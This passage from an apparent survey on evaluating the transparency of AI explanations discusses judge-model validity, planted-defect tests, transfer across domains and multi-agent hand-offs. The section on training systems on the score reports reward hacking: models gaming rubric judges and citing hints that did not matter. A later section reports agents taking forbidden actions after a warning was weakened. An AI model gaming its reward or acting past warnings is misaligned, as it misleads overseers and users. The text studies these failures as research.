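Even good agreement with the right people can hide problems with individual texts. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, had 17 small open models rate the same summaries and asked whether people and models found the same ones hard to judge. They used a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing that splits each rating into several influences:

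$$\log\frac{P(\text{rating}=c+1)}{P(\text{rating}=c)} = \theta - \rho - \delta - \tau_c$$

Here $\theta$ is the quality of the summary, $\rho$ is the severity of the rater, $\delta$ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and $\tau_c$ is the difficulty of getting from point $c$ on the scale to the next. The fitted model gives a predicted value for every rating. Cong and colleagues count a summary as hard to judge when its actual ratings stay far from the predicted ones.

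People's and models' estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.37, but their estimates of which cases were hard had a correlation of only 0.09. When the researchers kept only the experts and the larger judge models, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the correlation for hard cases stayed at 0.09. Most of the rise for quality came from removing the crowdworkers, which fits Narayanan's result.

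The mismatch depended on the criterion. Judging consistency, which means checking a summary against its source, was hard for the models in 75% of cases and for people in 51%. Judging coherence was hard for the models in 35% of cases and for people in 57%. If the same holds for explanations, judge models may be least dependable on criteria that require checking evidence.

Some of the mismatch may be noise, because a hardness measure based on three to eight human raters is probably not very reliable, and that alone would lower the correlation. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that a judge which ranks explanations well on average will assess a particular patient's explanation correctly, or that the explanations it has difficulty assessing will be the same ones a clinician finds hard.

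### Planting a defect

Correlations don't show what caused the scores, so Cronbach and Meehl also recommended experiments that change the quality being measured. One of their examples is a maze test meant to measure planning. After brain operations, patients did worse on the maze but no worse on ordinary verbal tests. Porteus, who invented the maze test, took this as evidence that it measured planning better than the verbal tests did.

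An evaluator can similarly edit an explanation to test a faithfulness score. Suppose the heart-disease model had disclosed the true cause of its prediction, the patient's age: "He is 62, reports chest pain and has high cholesterol, and all of this points to heart disease." Deleting the age gives "He reports chest pain and has high cholesterol, and all of this points to heart disease." This reads just as well, but a valid faithfulness score should fall because the true cause is missing. The evaluator also needs some edits that should not lower the score.

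| Edit | Faithfulness score | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the age | Should fall | Should stay the same |
| Change "reports" to "complains of" | Should stay the same | Should stay the same |
| Add grammatical mistakes but keep the age | Should stay the same | Should fall |
| Delete the age, for a model whose answers don't depend on it | Should not fall | Should stay the same |

The first and last rows use the same edit, so a scorer that reads only the text will lower both scores or neither. If both fall, the scorer may just be giving higher scores to explanations with more reasons.

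*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals, turns the control for rewording into a formula. A judge compares each original with a subtly damaged version and, separately, with a harmless rewrite in the same style:

$$\text{adjusted preference} = P(\text{original wins} \mid \text{damaged}) - P(\text{original wins} \mid \text{rewritten})$$

A result of 0 means that the judge can't tell real damage from rewording.

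A judge model can find every planted mistake and still be useless, so it should also be tested on unaltered texts as a control. In *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), a judge model had to find content in the wrong section of clinical notes. It found the planted mistake in all 126 notes that had one, but it also flagged something in 28 of 40 unaltered notes. On average, it flagged 1.68 sentences in a note with a planted mistake and 1.60 in an unaltered note.

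Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, replaced one step with an illogical one in each of 450 correct solutions to mathematics problems. As judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 94.7% of the bad steps and o4-mini caught 92.0%. But DeepSeek-V3.1 also rejected 29.6% of the original steps, compared with 10.4% for o4-mini. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate gives 65.1 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 81.6 for o4-mini, so o4-mini was clearly the better judge despite catching slightly fewer bad steps.

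The other experiment is closer to the heart-disease case, because it removed steps without replacing them. When 70% of the middle steps were missing, the judges still gave the solutions about 3 out of 4 for completeness. Some of those steps may have been dispensable, but the scores were also too high compared with those from a model that had access to the missing steps. Judges seem to mistake smooth text for complete text, so they could also overlook the omission of age from an explanation that reads smoothly.

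Judges also miss mistakes that look like normal technical writing. In *EngTrace* (2025), researchers misstated a rule, criterion or formula in 60 correct engineering solutions, and four judge models marked at most about a third of these as errors.

Tests of behaviour need validating too. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created cases in which they knew the real reason for a model's answer. For example, they could make one copy of a model treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another copy treat London as the capital. Both copies should then answer that Paris is not the capital. The explanation "because Berlin is the capital" is true of only the first copy, so a good faithfulness metric should score it higher for that copy. Random scoring would do this half the time.

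None of the seven metrics that Zaman and Srivastava tested beat guessing on every task with both models. The most reliable one, which rewords a model's written reasoning and checks whether its answer stays the same, beat guessing in 5 of the 8 combinations of task and model. The word-insertion test scored zero throughout. That score exaggerates the test's weakness, because the test gives only a yes or a no, so the true and false explanations usually tie, and Zaman and Srivastava counted ties as failures. On one of the four tasks, the models also did not properly adopt the false beliefs. Even so, researchers who publish a new faithfulness metric could reasonably begin by testing it in a similar way.

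### Training systems on the score

Evidence that a transparency measure is valid applies to the kind of text that the evaluator tested, and training a system to score well on the measure changes the text. Cronbach and Meehl discuss the same problem with coaching for intelligence tests. The test may well measure intellectual ability if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, but it is a poor measure if only the scores improve.

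Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, followed this process in a small language model they trained to answer medical and science questions. The reward was a rubric score from a judge model, GPT-4o-mini. Three much stronger models applied the same rubrics as a check, without affecting the training. GPT-4o-mini's scores rose sharply, but the stronger judges' scores rose much less and then levelled off.

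On medical questions, all three stronger judges rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited early in training, and 65% of those it newly credited at the end. On a separate medical benchmark, the model being trained improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of that gain by step 450.

GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, never stated the required claim, or was merely on the right topic. A developer who rewards explanations for naming every input that reversed the answer could run into all of these mistakes. For example, the heart-disease model might learn to write "his general risk profile" instead of "his age".

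Using a better judge in training reduced the problem a lot but did not eliminate it. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the share of wrongly credited criteria on medical questions stayed between 15 and 21%. But strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric and the answers from before training when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. This is a failure of coverage, because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things and did not penalise important faults.

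A partial remedy, proposed in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is to leave a random selection of the criteria out of the reward at every training step, so that the model can't rely on exploiting the same ones. Leaving out 30 to 50% worked best and barely lowered the score on the full rubric. Cheah and colleagues instead rewarded disclosure of real influences, which makes good style less useful to the model. But models can game this reward too. The smaller model trained by Karvonen and colleagues learned to cite a hint whether or not it had mattered.

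A developer who trains a model on a score should therefore repeat the planted-defect test on the trained model's explanations. If replacing "62" with "his general risk profile" no longer lowers the faithfulness score, the earlier evidence of validity doesn't apply to the trained model.

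## Can a measure made for one domain be used in another?

A transparency measure that works for medical diagnoses may not work for court cases, because the explanations have different contents and readers. The table compares the heart-disease explanation with one from software that predicts whether a court will find a breach of human rights.

| What changes | Diagnosis of heart disease | Prediction about a court case |
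|---|---|---|
| Readers | Patients and clinicians | Applicants, lawyers and judges |
| Question to answer | What is wrong, and what should we do next? | Which right did the state breach, and how? |
| Evidence | Symptoms, test results, clinical studies | Facts of the case, laws, earlier judgments |
| Costly omission | A finding that would change the treatment | A fact or legal exception that would change the outcome |
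| Usual style | Short notes with abbreviations | Long paragraphs in order of events, with citations |

Moving to a new domain affects some measures more than others. New readers mainly affect ratings of comprehensibility and plausibility, and new kinds of evidence mainly affect traceability. Tests of behaviour depend less on the reader, since they check whether a change to the input, such as a patient's age, reverses the model's answer. But these tests can be harder to run in another domain. A researcher can change the age in a patient's record by editing one number, while changing one fact in a court case may contradict several others.

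Even if a measure can be applied in two domains, its scores may mean different things in each. For example, Mayne and colleagues found a much lower simulatability gain for moral dilemmas than for diabetes records. Models may explain their moral choices less faithfully, or those choices may be harder to predict from any explanation. Rubrik is meant for explanations of any choice, but none of the four tasks used to test it were medical or legal, so its scores in those domains could be just as ambiguous.

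### Testing whether scores mean the same thing

Measurement equivalence is the condition that the same score means the same thing in both domains. Psychologists usually call it measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests made for people, uses a definition that Meredith published in 1993. Applied to explanations, it reads:

$$P(\text{score} \mid \text{quality}, \text{domain}) = P(\text{score} \mid \text{quality})$$

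In words, once we know an explanation's true quality, learning its domain should not help us predict its score. Nobody can observe true quality, so researchers estimate it from several items, using a model like this for each one:

$$\text{item score} = \text{intercept} + \text{loading} \times \text{quality} + \text{noise}$$

They then test for equivalence in three steps:

1. **Configural:** do the same items belong together in both domains? If not, then according to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, nobody should compare the scores at all.
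2. **Metric:** are the loadings equal, so that a one-point rise in quality raises each item by the same amount in both domains?
3. **Scalar:** are the intercepts equal too, so that equally good explanations get the same item scores on average?

Each step adds a restriction to the model, and the researchers check whether the new version fits the data noticeably worse. A common rule allows a drop of up to 0.01 in the comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit, but *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* reports no consensus on the cut-offs.

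Suppose an item has a loading of 0.8 in both domains, but its intercept is 1.0 in law and 0.4 in medicine. A legal explanation of quality 3 scores 3.4 on average, and an equally good medical one scores 2.8. The item still helps rank explanations within each domain, but comparing the two averages would wrongly favour law.

Questionnaires often transfer only partly from one group to another. *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* tested whether its scales worked the same way in Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples. The scales passed the first two steps of the test, but at the third the fit index fell by between 0.023 and 0.061. The researchers could therefore compare how the traits were related in the two samples, but they advise caution about comparing the averages.

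### When one item behaves differently

A single item, such as "cites its sources", can also make a comparison between domains misleading. In law, a citation to a statute or an earlier judgment is often part of the reason for a decision, because the court has to follow it. In medicine, a citation may point to a study of other patients or to the patient's own notes, and only the notes can confirm a detail such as the patient having reported chest pain. Lawyers also cite sources routinely, while a clinician may explain a diagnosis well without citing any.

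To check the item, an evaluator can group explanations by their score on all the *other* items and compare the domains within each group. In these invented numbers, the item is much easier to pass in law:

| Score on the other items | Legal explanations that pass | Medical explanations that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 10% |
| Middle | 70% | 30% |
| High | 90% | 50% |

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted items and a maximum of 100 points, and legal explanations score an average of four points higher on one item than equally good medical ones. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. The evaluator could leave that item out when comparing the domains and still use it within each.

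*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reports a similar check on exam questions. The researchers had 102 language models answer the same 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages. Some languages are harder for the models overall, so to isolate changes in particular questions, the researchers aligned each language's scale with the English one. As "anchors" for the alignment, they used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least. They then measured how far each remaining question shifted. The instability came from particular questions. Some kept nearly the same rank in every language, while others moved across most of the 250 places.

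The method cannot detect a bias shared by every item in a rubric. If every item were easier to pass in law, the anchors would be easier too, and the evaluator would mistake the easier rubric for better explanations. Detecting such a bias requires evidence from outside the rubric, such as a test of behaviour.

Explanations may be especially prone to these problems because they are prose. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025) compared countries' results in international school tests and found the least item bias in mathematics, more in science and the most in reading. It suggests that items that depend more on language are more sensitive to translation and culture.

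### Legal experts and extracted reasons

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, tried two general-purpose explanation methods, MaRC and ISR, in law. They trained a language model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, then used the two methods to extract the parts of each case that mattered most to the prediction. Because these explanations were extracts from the cases, the results apply only indirectly to natural-language explanations.

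MaRC did well on automatic tests of faithfulness. One test keeps only the extracts and measures how much of the model's confidence remains. MaRC scored 0.61, compared with 0.25 for randomly chosen text and 0.28 for ISR. Another test removes the extracts and measures how much confidence the model loses. MaRC scored 0.78, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen text and 0.62 for ISR.

For the legal evaluation, one expert read the facts of ten cases in which the Court had found a violation and marked the passages that supported this outcome. A second expert then judged 30 sets of extracts, one per case from each of the first expert, MaRC and ISR, on whether they supported the finding of a violation and whether they were enough to infer one. ISR's extracts did neither in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's did neither in seven. Many were sentence fragments, such as "stated that, based". The first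 expert had marked whole paragraphs and kept the order of events.

The extracts may still report the model faithfully. If the model relies on stray words and dates, a faithful extract would look senseless to a lawyer. But MaRC's good scores on the automatic tests clearly did not mean that a lawyer could use its extracts.

The experts also disagreed with one another. Four of them wrote the rating guidelines over twelve pilot cases, meeting after each round to settle questions such as when an extract "supports" a conclusion. In a training round on five other cases, they judged every extract separately. Their agreement was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR by Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that allows more than two raters. The team later dropped the separate judgments because single extracts carried too little information. One expert gave all the main ratings, so we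 don't know whether another lawyer would have agreed.

Three judge models answered the same two questions about the 30 sets. On whether the extracts were enough to infer a violation, Llama 3.1's kappa with the expert was 0.40, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 (almost no agreement) to 0.71 (good agreement). Gemma 2's kappa was −0.03. When the judges were given four of the expert's verdicts on similar cases, Gemma's kappa rose to 0.20 and Llama's fell to 0.30, but both changes could easily be due to chance.

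When the researchers also polished the wording of the expert's comments in these examples, the kappa between Gemma and a third judge, Mixtral, was 0.87, up from 0.19 without examples. But their kappas with the expert were still only 0.21 and 0.19, so the examples seem to have brought the two judges closer to each other but not to the expert. All three judges are older open models. Current ones may well do better, but that would also be hard to establish with a sample of 30.

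### Adapting a clinical instrument

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) moves a measure to a new domain more carefully. It adapts the PDQI-9, a questionnaire for rating notes that doctors write, to rate summaries that language models write from a patient's earlier notes. Several items in the new version, the PDSQI-9, would also suit explanations.

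Nine people, including doctors, software developers and data scientists, adapted the questionnaire in three rounds. They first dropped two items that other items now covered, and added one on stigmatizing language and one on citations to the original notes. They then wrote descriptions for the scoring levels. The levels for omissions depend on what the reader has to do. For example, leaving out a bone-density scan is a serious omission if a consultant has recommended that the family doctor arrange it, but a lesser one if the consultant has already ordered it. Finally, three senior doctors tried out the items until they agreed on the definitions and instructions.

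Seven doctors, trained on shared examples, then completed 779 evaluations. Overall reliability was 0.867, but this is the reliability of an *average* over five raters. The standard formula for working backwards gives about 0.57 for a single rater (0.867/(5 − 4 × 0.867)), which is the more relevant figure for a hospital where one clinician scores each text. Reliability also varied widely between items:

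| Item | Reliability of five raters' average | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Succinct | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Thorough | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Accurate | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Comprehensible | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The low figures for comprehensibility are probably due more to the language models that wrote the summaries than to the item. These models rarely write unclear text, so no summary got the lowest mark and the median was 5 out of 5, which left the raters few differences to agree on. The raters agreed most about citations, which are easy to see. But citation scores correlated with scores for organisation and brevity, and hardly at all with accuracy, so they would be a poor substitute for checking the facts.

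The PDSQI-9 clearly separated the best summaries from the worst. However, the best came from GPT-4o with clean instructions, and the worst came from weaker models that the researchers had told to make mistakes. These summaries differ in many ways, so the test doesn't show that the PDSQI-9 would detect a single important omission in a polished summary.

Even moving a measure from one hospital to another can cause problems. In *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues (2025) applied a rubric for clinical reasoning to trainee doctors' notes in New York and Cincinnati. Part of the rubric scores how well a note explains the reasoning behind the diagnosis. Human raters were about as consistent on this part in Cincinnati (0.84) as in New York (0.77).

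Software was harder to transfer. The researchers trained a language model to pick out the notes with the best explanations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.81 in New York and 0.72 in Cincinnati, even after further training on notes from there. The gap could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Cincinnati runs from 0.51 to 0.93. For another part of the rubric, the list of possible diagnoses, the researchers used a simpler program that counts diagnoses and looks for words that rank them. It worked in Cincinnati without retraining and did better there than the language model.

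### Why a common scale doesn't help

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, September 2026) proposes converting every measure to one scale, from 0 ("unacceptable") to 4 ("excellent"). The scale covers chatbots, agents and systems that handle images or sound, and six rules convert the original metrics. For rates where higher is better, such as accuracy, 0.8 or more scores 4 and less than 0.2 scores 0. For rates where lower is better, less than 0.05 scores 4 and 0.4 or more scores 0. The other four rules cover continuous errors, costs relative to a budget, rates with a target range and comparisons with other systems.

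The same labels can earn very different marks depending on the metric. The two raters described earlier gave 85 of 100 explanations the same label, with a kappa of 0.31. If we treat one rater's labels as correct, the other rater is 85% accurate and earns a 4. The framework uses the same cut-offs for kappa, so a kappa of 0.31 earns a 1.

A written answer in which 85% of the claims have support earns a 4, because the metric for written answers is the share of *supported* claims. An image description with the same level of support earns only a 2, because the metric there is the share of *unsupported* claims, which is 15%. When systems are compared with each other, the top quarter of the pool gets a 4, so a system's mark can fall when better systems join, even though its explanations haven't changed.

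The name of a score can also mislead. Raza and colleagues define transparency to include understandable explanations grounded in evidence, but the only metric they use for a system's transparency score is calibration, which compares its stated confidence with its accuracy. A system could get a 4 for transparency without explaining anything. They count the share of supported claims, which they call faithfulness, towards safety instead.

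Raza and colleagues acknowledge that the original scales are not directly equivalent. They keep the original scores on record and want future work to adjust the cut-offs to each use. This adjustment is badly needed because, under the default cut-offs, a text is "excellent" even if a fifth of its claims lack support. That may be tolerable for a film recommendation but not for a diagnosis. Putting scores on one scale does not make them comparable, because two 4s can still stand for different levels of quality.

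### What usually survives a move

The evidence is limited and comes mostly from exams and clinical notes. Broad criteria seem to transfer best, provided that trained people apply them. *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions* reused four established instruments to rate the general quality of chatbots' medical information. But to judge clinical accuracy and harmful omissions, the researchers had to write new criteria for each question, based on the relevant guidelines.

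Dhar and colleagues' results suggest that an item's difficulty carries over between languages better than its ability to separate strong performers from weak ones. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking in all 11 languages, agreement was 0.54 for difficulty but only 0.19 for this ability. If rubrics behave similarly across domains, a developer should be wary of reusing weights or a shortened list of items chosen because they separated good explanations from bad ones in the old domain.

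Scoring examples, pass marks and published reliability figures should not be expected to hold in a new domain, because they depend on the original texts, raters and consequences. Software tuned to one domain's text is also risky to use in another. Methods of improving explanations may not transfer either. Zhu and colleagues found that rewriting that helped with mathematics did not reliably help with factual questions.

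### Moving a measure step by step

Suppose a developer wants to adapt a rubric for diagnoses to predictions about court cases.

1. **Redefine the reader and the purpose.** A lawyer deciding whether to appeal needs different information from an applicant who wants to know what happened. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* recommends writing down an explicit definition of the quality being assessed.
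2. **Have experts review every item.** They should decide what to keep, reword, drop or add. *Assessment of Clinical Reasoning During a High Stakes Medical Student OSCE*, which adapted a tool for a practical exam, dropped the items on students' awareness of their own thinking because a written patient note could not show it. Faithfulness likewise belongs in a test of behaviour.
3. **Write new scoring examples.** These should include legal explanations that pass, fail and fall near the boundary. An example about chest pain won't help a lawyer recognise a serious omission.
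4. **Score a pilot sample.** Several raters should score it independently, discuss their disagreements and revise the instructions. Namazov and colleagues needed four rounds.
5. **Estimate reliability again.** This requires new texts, because the raters have already discussed the pilot ones. The developer should report each item separately and use the number of raters who will score each text in practice. *Intelligence without intuition*, which applied a tool for assessing clinicians' reasoning to AI models, checked both agreement between raters and stability over time.
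6. **Repeat the validity tests.** These include the planted-defect test, now with the decisive fact deleted from a legal explanation, and the comparison of faithfulness scores with the system's behaviour. Anyone who wants to compare legal scores with medical ones must test measurement equivalence as well.
7. **Set new thresholds.** Experts should read explanations just above and below a proposed pass mark and consider what would happen if a reader relied on them. The right threshold depends on the use as well as the domain. Schaye and colleagues accepted a score of 0.75 for software that gives trainee doctors feedback, but they would set a higher bar for high-stakes assessment.

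## What has to be measured when several agents produce the answer?

In a multi-agent system, several AI agents exchange messages to produce an answer together, so the agent that writes the explanation may not be the one that made the decision. Suppose the hospital splits its heart-disease system into four agents that work in sequence. A diagnosing agent reads the record and decides on a diagnosis, a checking agent compares it with clinical guidelines, a coordinating agent summarises the case, and a writing agent explains the result to the patient.

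The diagnosing agent writes, "At 62, chest pain and high cholesterol point to heart disease." The checking agent confirms the diagnosis and mentions the age in passing. The coordinating agent leaves the age out of its summary, so the writing agent gives the patient the familiar explanation about chest pain and cholesterol. That explanation accurately relays everything in the summary but omits the factor that reversed the diagnosis. A score for the final text can't show which agent left out the age, and improving the writing agent wouldn't restore it.

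### Four things to score

An evaluator of such a system has four different objects to score.

| Object | Question | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's explanation | Does it report what determined that agent's own output? | The diagnosing agent's does |
| The messages between agents | Which reasons survive each hand-off? | Age is lost in the coordinating agent's summary |
| The attribution of the decision | Which agent's contribution determined the answer? | The diagnosing agent's |
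| The final account | Does it tell the user what determined the system's answer? | No, it omits age |

The behavioural tests described earlier work for a single agent's explanation, but the agent's input now includes other agents' messages, and its explanations may get worse as that input grows. *TriEx* (2026) compared poker-playing agents' explanations with their actions and with figures such as the pot odds, the price of staying in relative to the money at stake. Once the shared cards were on the table, far more of the explanations contained contradictions, implausible reasons or important omissions. An explanation that fits the pot odds is sensible, but the agent may have acted for another reason.

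The final explanation is hard to get right when the agent writing it did not make the decision. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) proposes that an agent explaining another model's decisions should test each claim in its draft by querying that model. The agent then labels each claim supported, contradicted or unresolved before writing the final version. In the hospital example, the writing agent could ask the diagnosing agent what it would diagnose if the same man were 41.

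### What builders want to see

Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who had built multi-agent systems and used them in their own work. Eight had technical jobs, and five had jobs such as product manager or designer. They wanted transparency for three audiences:

- **Developers** need the inner workings. One participant wanted to know at every moment what an agent knows when it makes a decision, because errors can enter there.
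- **Users** need a summary they can follow, and a clear statement of what the system can't do.
- **Auditors** need a chain from the answer back to the data and the steps that produced it.

Users' and auditors' needs conflict. A full log may overwhelm a user (one participant complained that the agents "talk a lot"), while a short summary may leave out what an auditor has to check. A single transparency score would have to favour one audience, so it makes more sense to score the log for developers and auditors, and the final account for users.

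The "catch-22" in the title is about timing. One participant said that transparency is essential for long-term trust, but that customers first want proof that the system works. They ask for transparency only once they depend on the system. By then it may be too late to score past decisions, because nobody can examine messages that the system did not log.

The interviews show what a few early builders at one company wanted, but not whether any of these measures would help the people they are meant for. Research is also thin. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent discussions of trustworthy AI often leave out how to trace decisions across agents. It proposes a Component Synergy Score, but this measures how well agents collaborate, and agents can collaborate well and still produce a misleading explanation.

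### One agent against several in intensive care

Chen, Albarqawi and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Decision-Making*, gave transparency scores to a single-agent and a multi-agent system. Both predicted whether intensive-care patients would die and how long they would stay. The paper says the multi-agent system has six agents but lists seven. Three interpret laboratory results, vital signs and the clinical context. The other four integrate these findings, make the prediction, validate it and assess transparency.

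The researchers tested the systems on 150 patients, of whom 76 had died and 74 had survived. The transparency score combined explainability, interpretability and traceability. Over eight runs, it averaged 86.21 for the single agent and 85.50 for the multi-agent system. The multi-agent system predicted death or survival slightly better, with 59% accuracy compared with 56%, though predicting death for every patient would have been 51% accurate.

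Several agents were slightly more accurate than one and scored slightly lower on transparency, but the transparency scores can't support the conclusion that their explanations were less transparent. One of the system's own agents does the scoring, and the paper reports no comparison with human ratings. The agent might give higher scores to fluent or detailed text, as other judge models do. None of the three parts of the score is a test of behaviour, so an explanation that omitted the decisive factor could still score well.

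The paper also doesn't describe how the single-agent system was set up, so readers can't tell whether the scorer saw the same kind of text from both systems. Even if the scorer did, nobody tested measurement equivalence, and a given traceability score may mean something different when there are seven agents to trace instead of one.

*SymScore* (Cawiding, Lee and colleagues, 2024), the work cited as the model for the score, doesn't help here because it does not analyse explanations or measure their transparency. It presents a transparent way to calculate a score, using points tables for shortened sleep questionnaires. Each answer earns a number of points, and a clinician adds them up to estimate the result of the full questionnaire or the risk of a sleep disorder, so anyone can see how the total arises. The method performed well. For a six-question version of a 60-question insomnia questionnaire,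 the table accounted for 77% of the variation in the full score, compared with 82% for the machine-learning model it was meant to replace.

The gap of 0.71 points may also be due to chance. The paper gives only averages, without the spread between runs. Assuming eight independent runs per system, the gap would be statistically significant under the usual test only if the standard deviation between runs was below about 0.66 points. Language models often vary more than that from run to run. At most, the study shows that this scorer gave the two systems similar marks.

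### How much a hand-off loses

Suppose each hand-off in the hospital keeps any given decisive reason with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The diagnosing agent's reasons pass through three hand-offs before the patient reads them, so the expected share that survives is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$$

or about 73%. An evaluator who scored each hand-off separately and averaged the results would report 90%. The average describes a typical hand-off, but the patient gets the result of all three. After ten hand-offs, the average would still be 90%, and only about 35% of the reasons would be left.

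Some reasons are also easier to lose than others. Suppose eight reasons in ten always survive and the other two each have a 50% chance of surviving each hand-off. The first hand-off still keeps 90% of the reasons on average. After three, 82.5% survive, compared with 73% if every reason had the same 90% chance at each hand-off, but only one in eight of the fragile reasons is left. If age is a fragile reason, the overall share overstates its chance of surviving. An evaluator should therefore follow each decisive reason through the whole chain.

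Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured a similar loss with 56 small text-based puzzles with hidden rules. Eight agents played in turn, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. A fact about the rules that was stated correctly in one note was also stated correctly in the next 89% of the time for GPT-6.1 Sol and 87% for GPT-6 Astra, two OpenAI models. At those rates, 70% and 66% of the facts would remain after three hand-offs. The rates could be different for the reasons behind a decision than for facts about a puzzle. Liu's agents could also rediscover a missing fact by playing, whereas a writing agent that never sees the patient's record can't rediscover his age.

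Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. Liu let the writer of each note read the full record of all earlier games, but kept the 300-character limit. On the ten puzzles where each model had lost most, this recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, but only 40% for a weaker model. Asking the writers to revise the previous note, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open, made little difference. These results suggest letting the agent that writes the explanation read the diagnosing agent's original message instead of the coordinating agent's summary.

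Evaluators can sometimes count hand-off losses directly. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tested a system in which a lead agent delegates programming to another agent that sees only the lead agent's instructions. The finished program must use certain field names, which are easy to search for. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the lead agent had a required name but never passed it on. The study counted separately the cases where the lead agent never obtained the name and those where the programming agent received it but still made a mistake. It treated a name that arrived after the code was written as the programming agent's mistake, so the true rate of hand-off loss may be higher. An evaluator could classify the omissions in an explanation in the same way, since each cause needs a different repair. A patient's age, for example, may be missing because the diagnosing agent never read it, because a later agent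 dropped it, or because the writing agent received it and left it out.

### When a reason survives but loses its force

A word search is not enough when a message keeps the topic but changes its importance. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to send a summary to an outside company before a security review has approved it. A reviewing agent correctly reports that approval is missing. The next message still mentions the approval but describes it as a formality, and the agent that receives it tries to send the summary. In the hospital example, the checking agent would weaken the diagnosing agent's reason in the same way by writing "age noted".

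Sun and colleagues tested several ways of rewriting such warnings. When they compressed a message repeatedly, the warning lost its force in 97.2% of cases, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 31.9%. A light summary weakened 25% of the warnings but led to no forbidden actions, so an evaluator who looked only at the final action would have missed the weakening. The tasks were artificial, and many of the hand-offs were designed to make the warning hard to preserve, so these figures don't estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

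Agents can also add unsupported information during a hand-off. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) measured how often agents' summaries contained permissions or restrictions that the record did not support. For two openly available models, 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries contained an unsupported restriction, and 0.1% and 1.3% contained an unsupported permission. The true rates may be higher, because the AI readers checked only summaries that a set of rules had flagged.

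In other systems, agents discuss a question until they settle on an answer, and the final account may not show that they disagreed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Some agents had given the right answer early on but did not persuade the others. Reasoning errors were as common in these discussions as in 500 successful ones, at 35%, but agents settled on an answer too early in 71% of the failed discussions and 20% of the successful ones. The model that labelled the discussions was given the outcome of the failed ones but not of the successful ones, which may have widened this gap.

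For a discussion like this, the final account should record whether any agent seriously disagreed. A clinician who reads that one of five agents suspected a different illness has a reason to look again. People can label problems in the agents' messages fairly consistently. Three annotators' sets of labels overlapped by 82% for broad categories and 73% for specific ones, though these figures don't correct for chance.

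### Tracing claims to the log

One suitable measure for the final account is the share of its claims that a reader can trace to a logged message:

$$\text{traceable share} = \frac{\text{claims in the final account that a logged message states}}{\text{all claims in the final account}}$$

Suppose the writing agent tells the patient that he reported chest pain, that his cholesterol is high and that his heart scan was abnormal. If no message mentions a scan, the traceable share is 2/3. Deleting the invented scan would raise it to 1, although the account would still omit age. The evaluator therefore also needs the reverse measure:

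$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{decisive reasons that reach the final account}}{\text{all decisive reasons}}$$

If chest pain, cholesterol and age were all decisive, coverage is 2/3 with or without the scan. We can't tell from the log alone which reasons were decisive, so measuring coverage also requires a test of behaviour.

A claim can be traced to an agent's earlier message and still be false, because the agent may have invented it. Claim-checking scores such as MATRAG's have the same weakness when the system's own reasoning counts as evidence. The evaluator should trace factual claims past the message to the patient's record or a test result.

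The log must contain what each agent received as well as what it wrote. For instance, if the writing agent omits age, only its input shows whether it received that information. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 184 logs of failed runs that recorded only the agents' outputs. In at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably work out which agent was responsible for the failure.

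### Naming the responsible agent

Most research on attributing outcomes to agents concerns failures. Who&When, a common benchmark from 2025, consists of 184 logs in which experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it went wrong. A model reads the log and tries to name both. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a specialised method that traces how errors spread through a run and looks for the correction that would have prevented the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports how recent models did when asked directly, without a specialised method. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in both studies.

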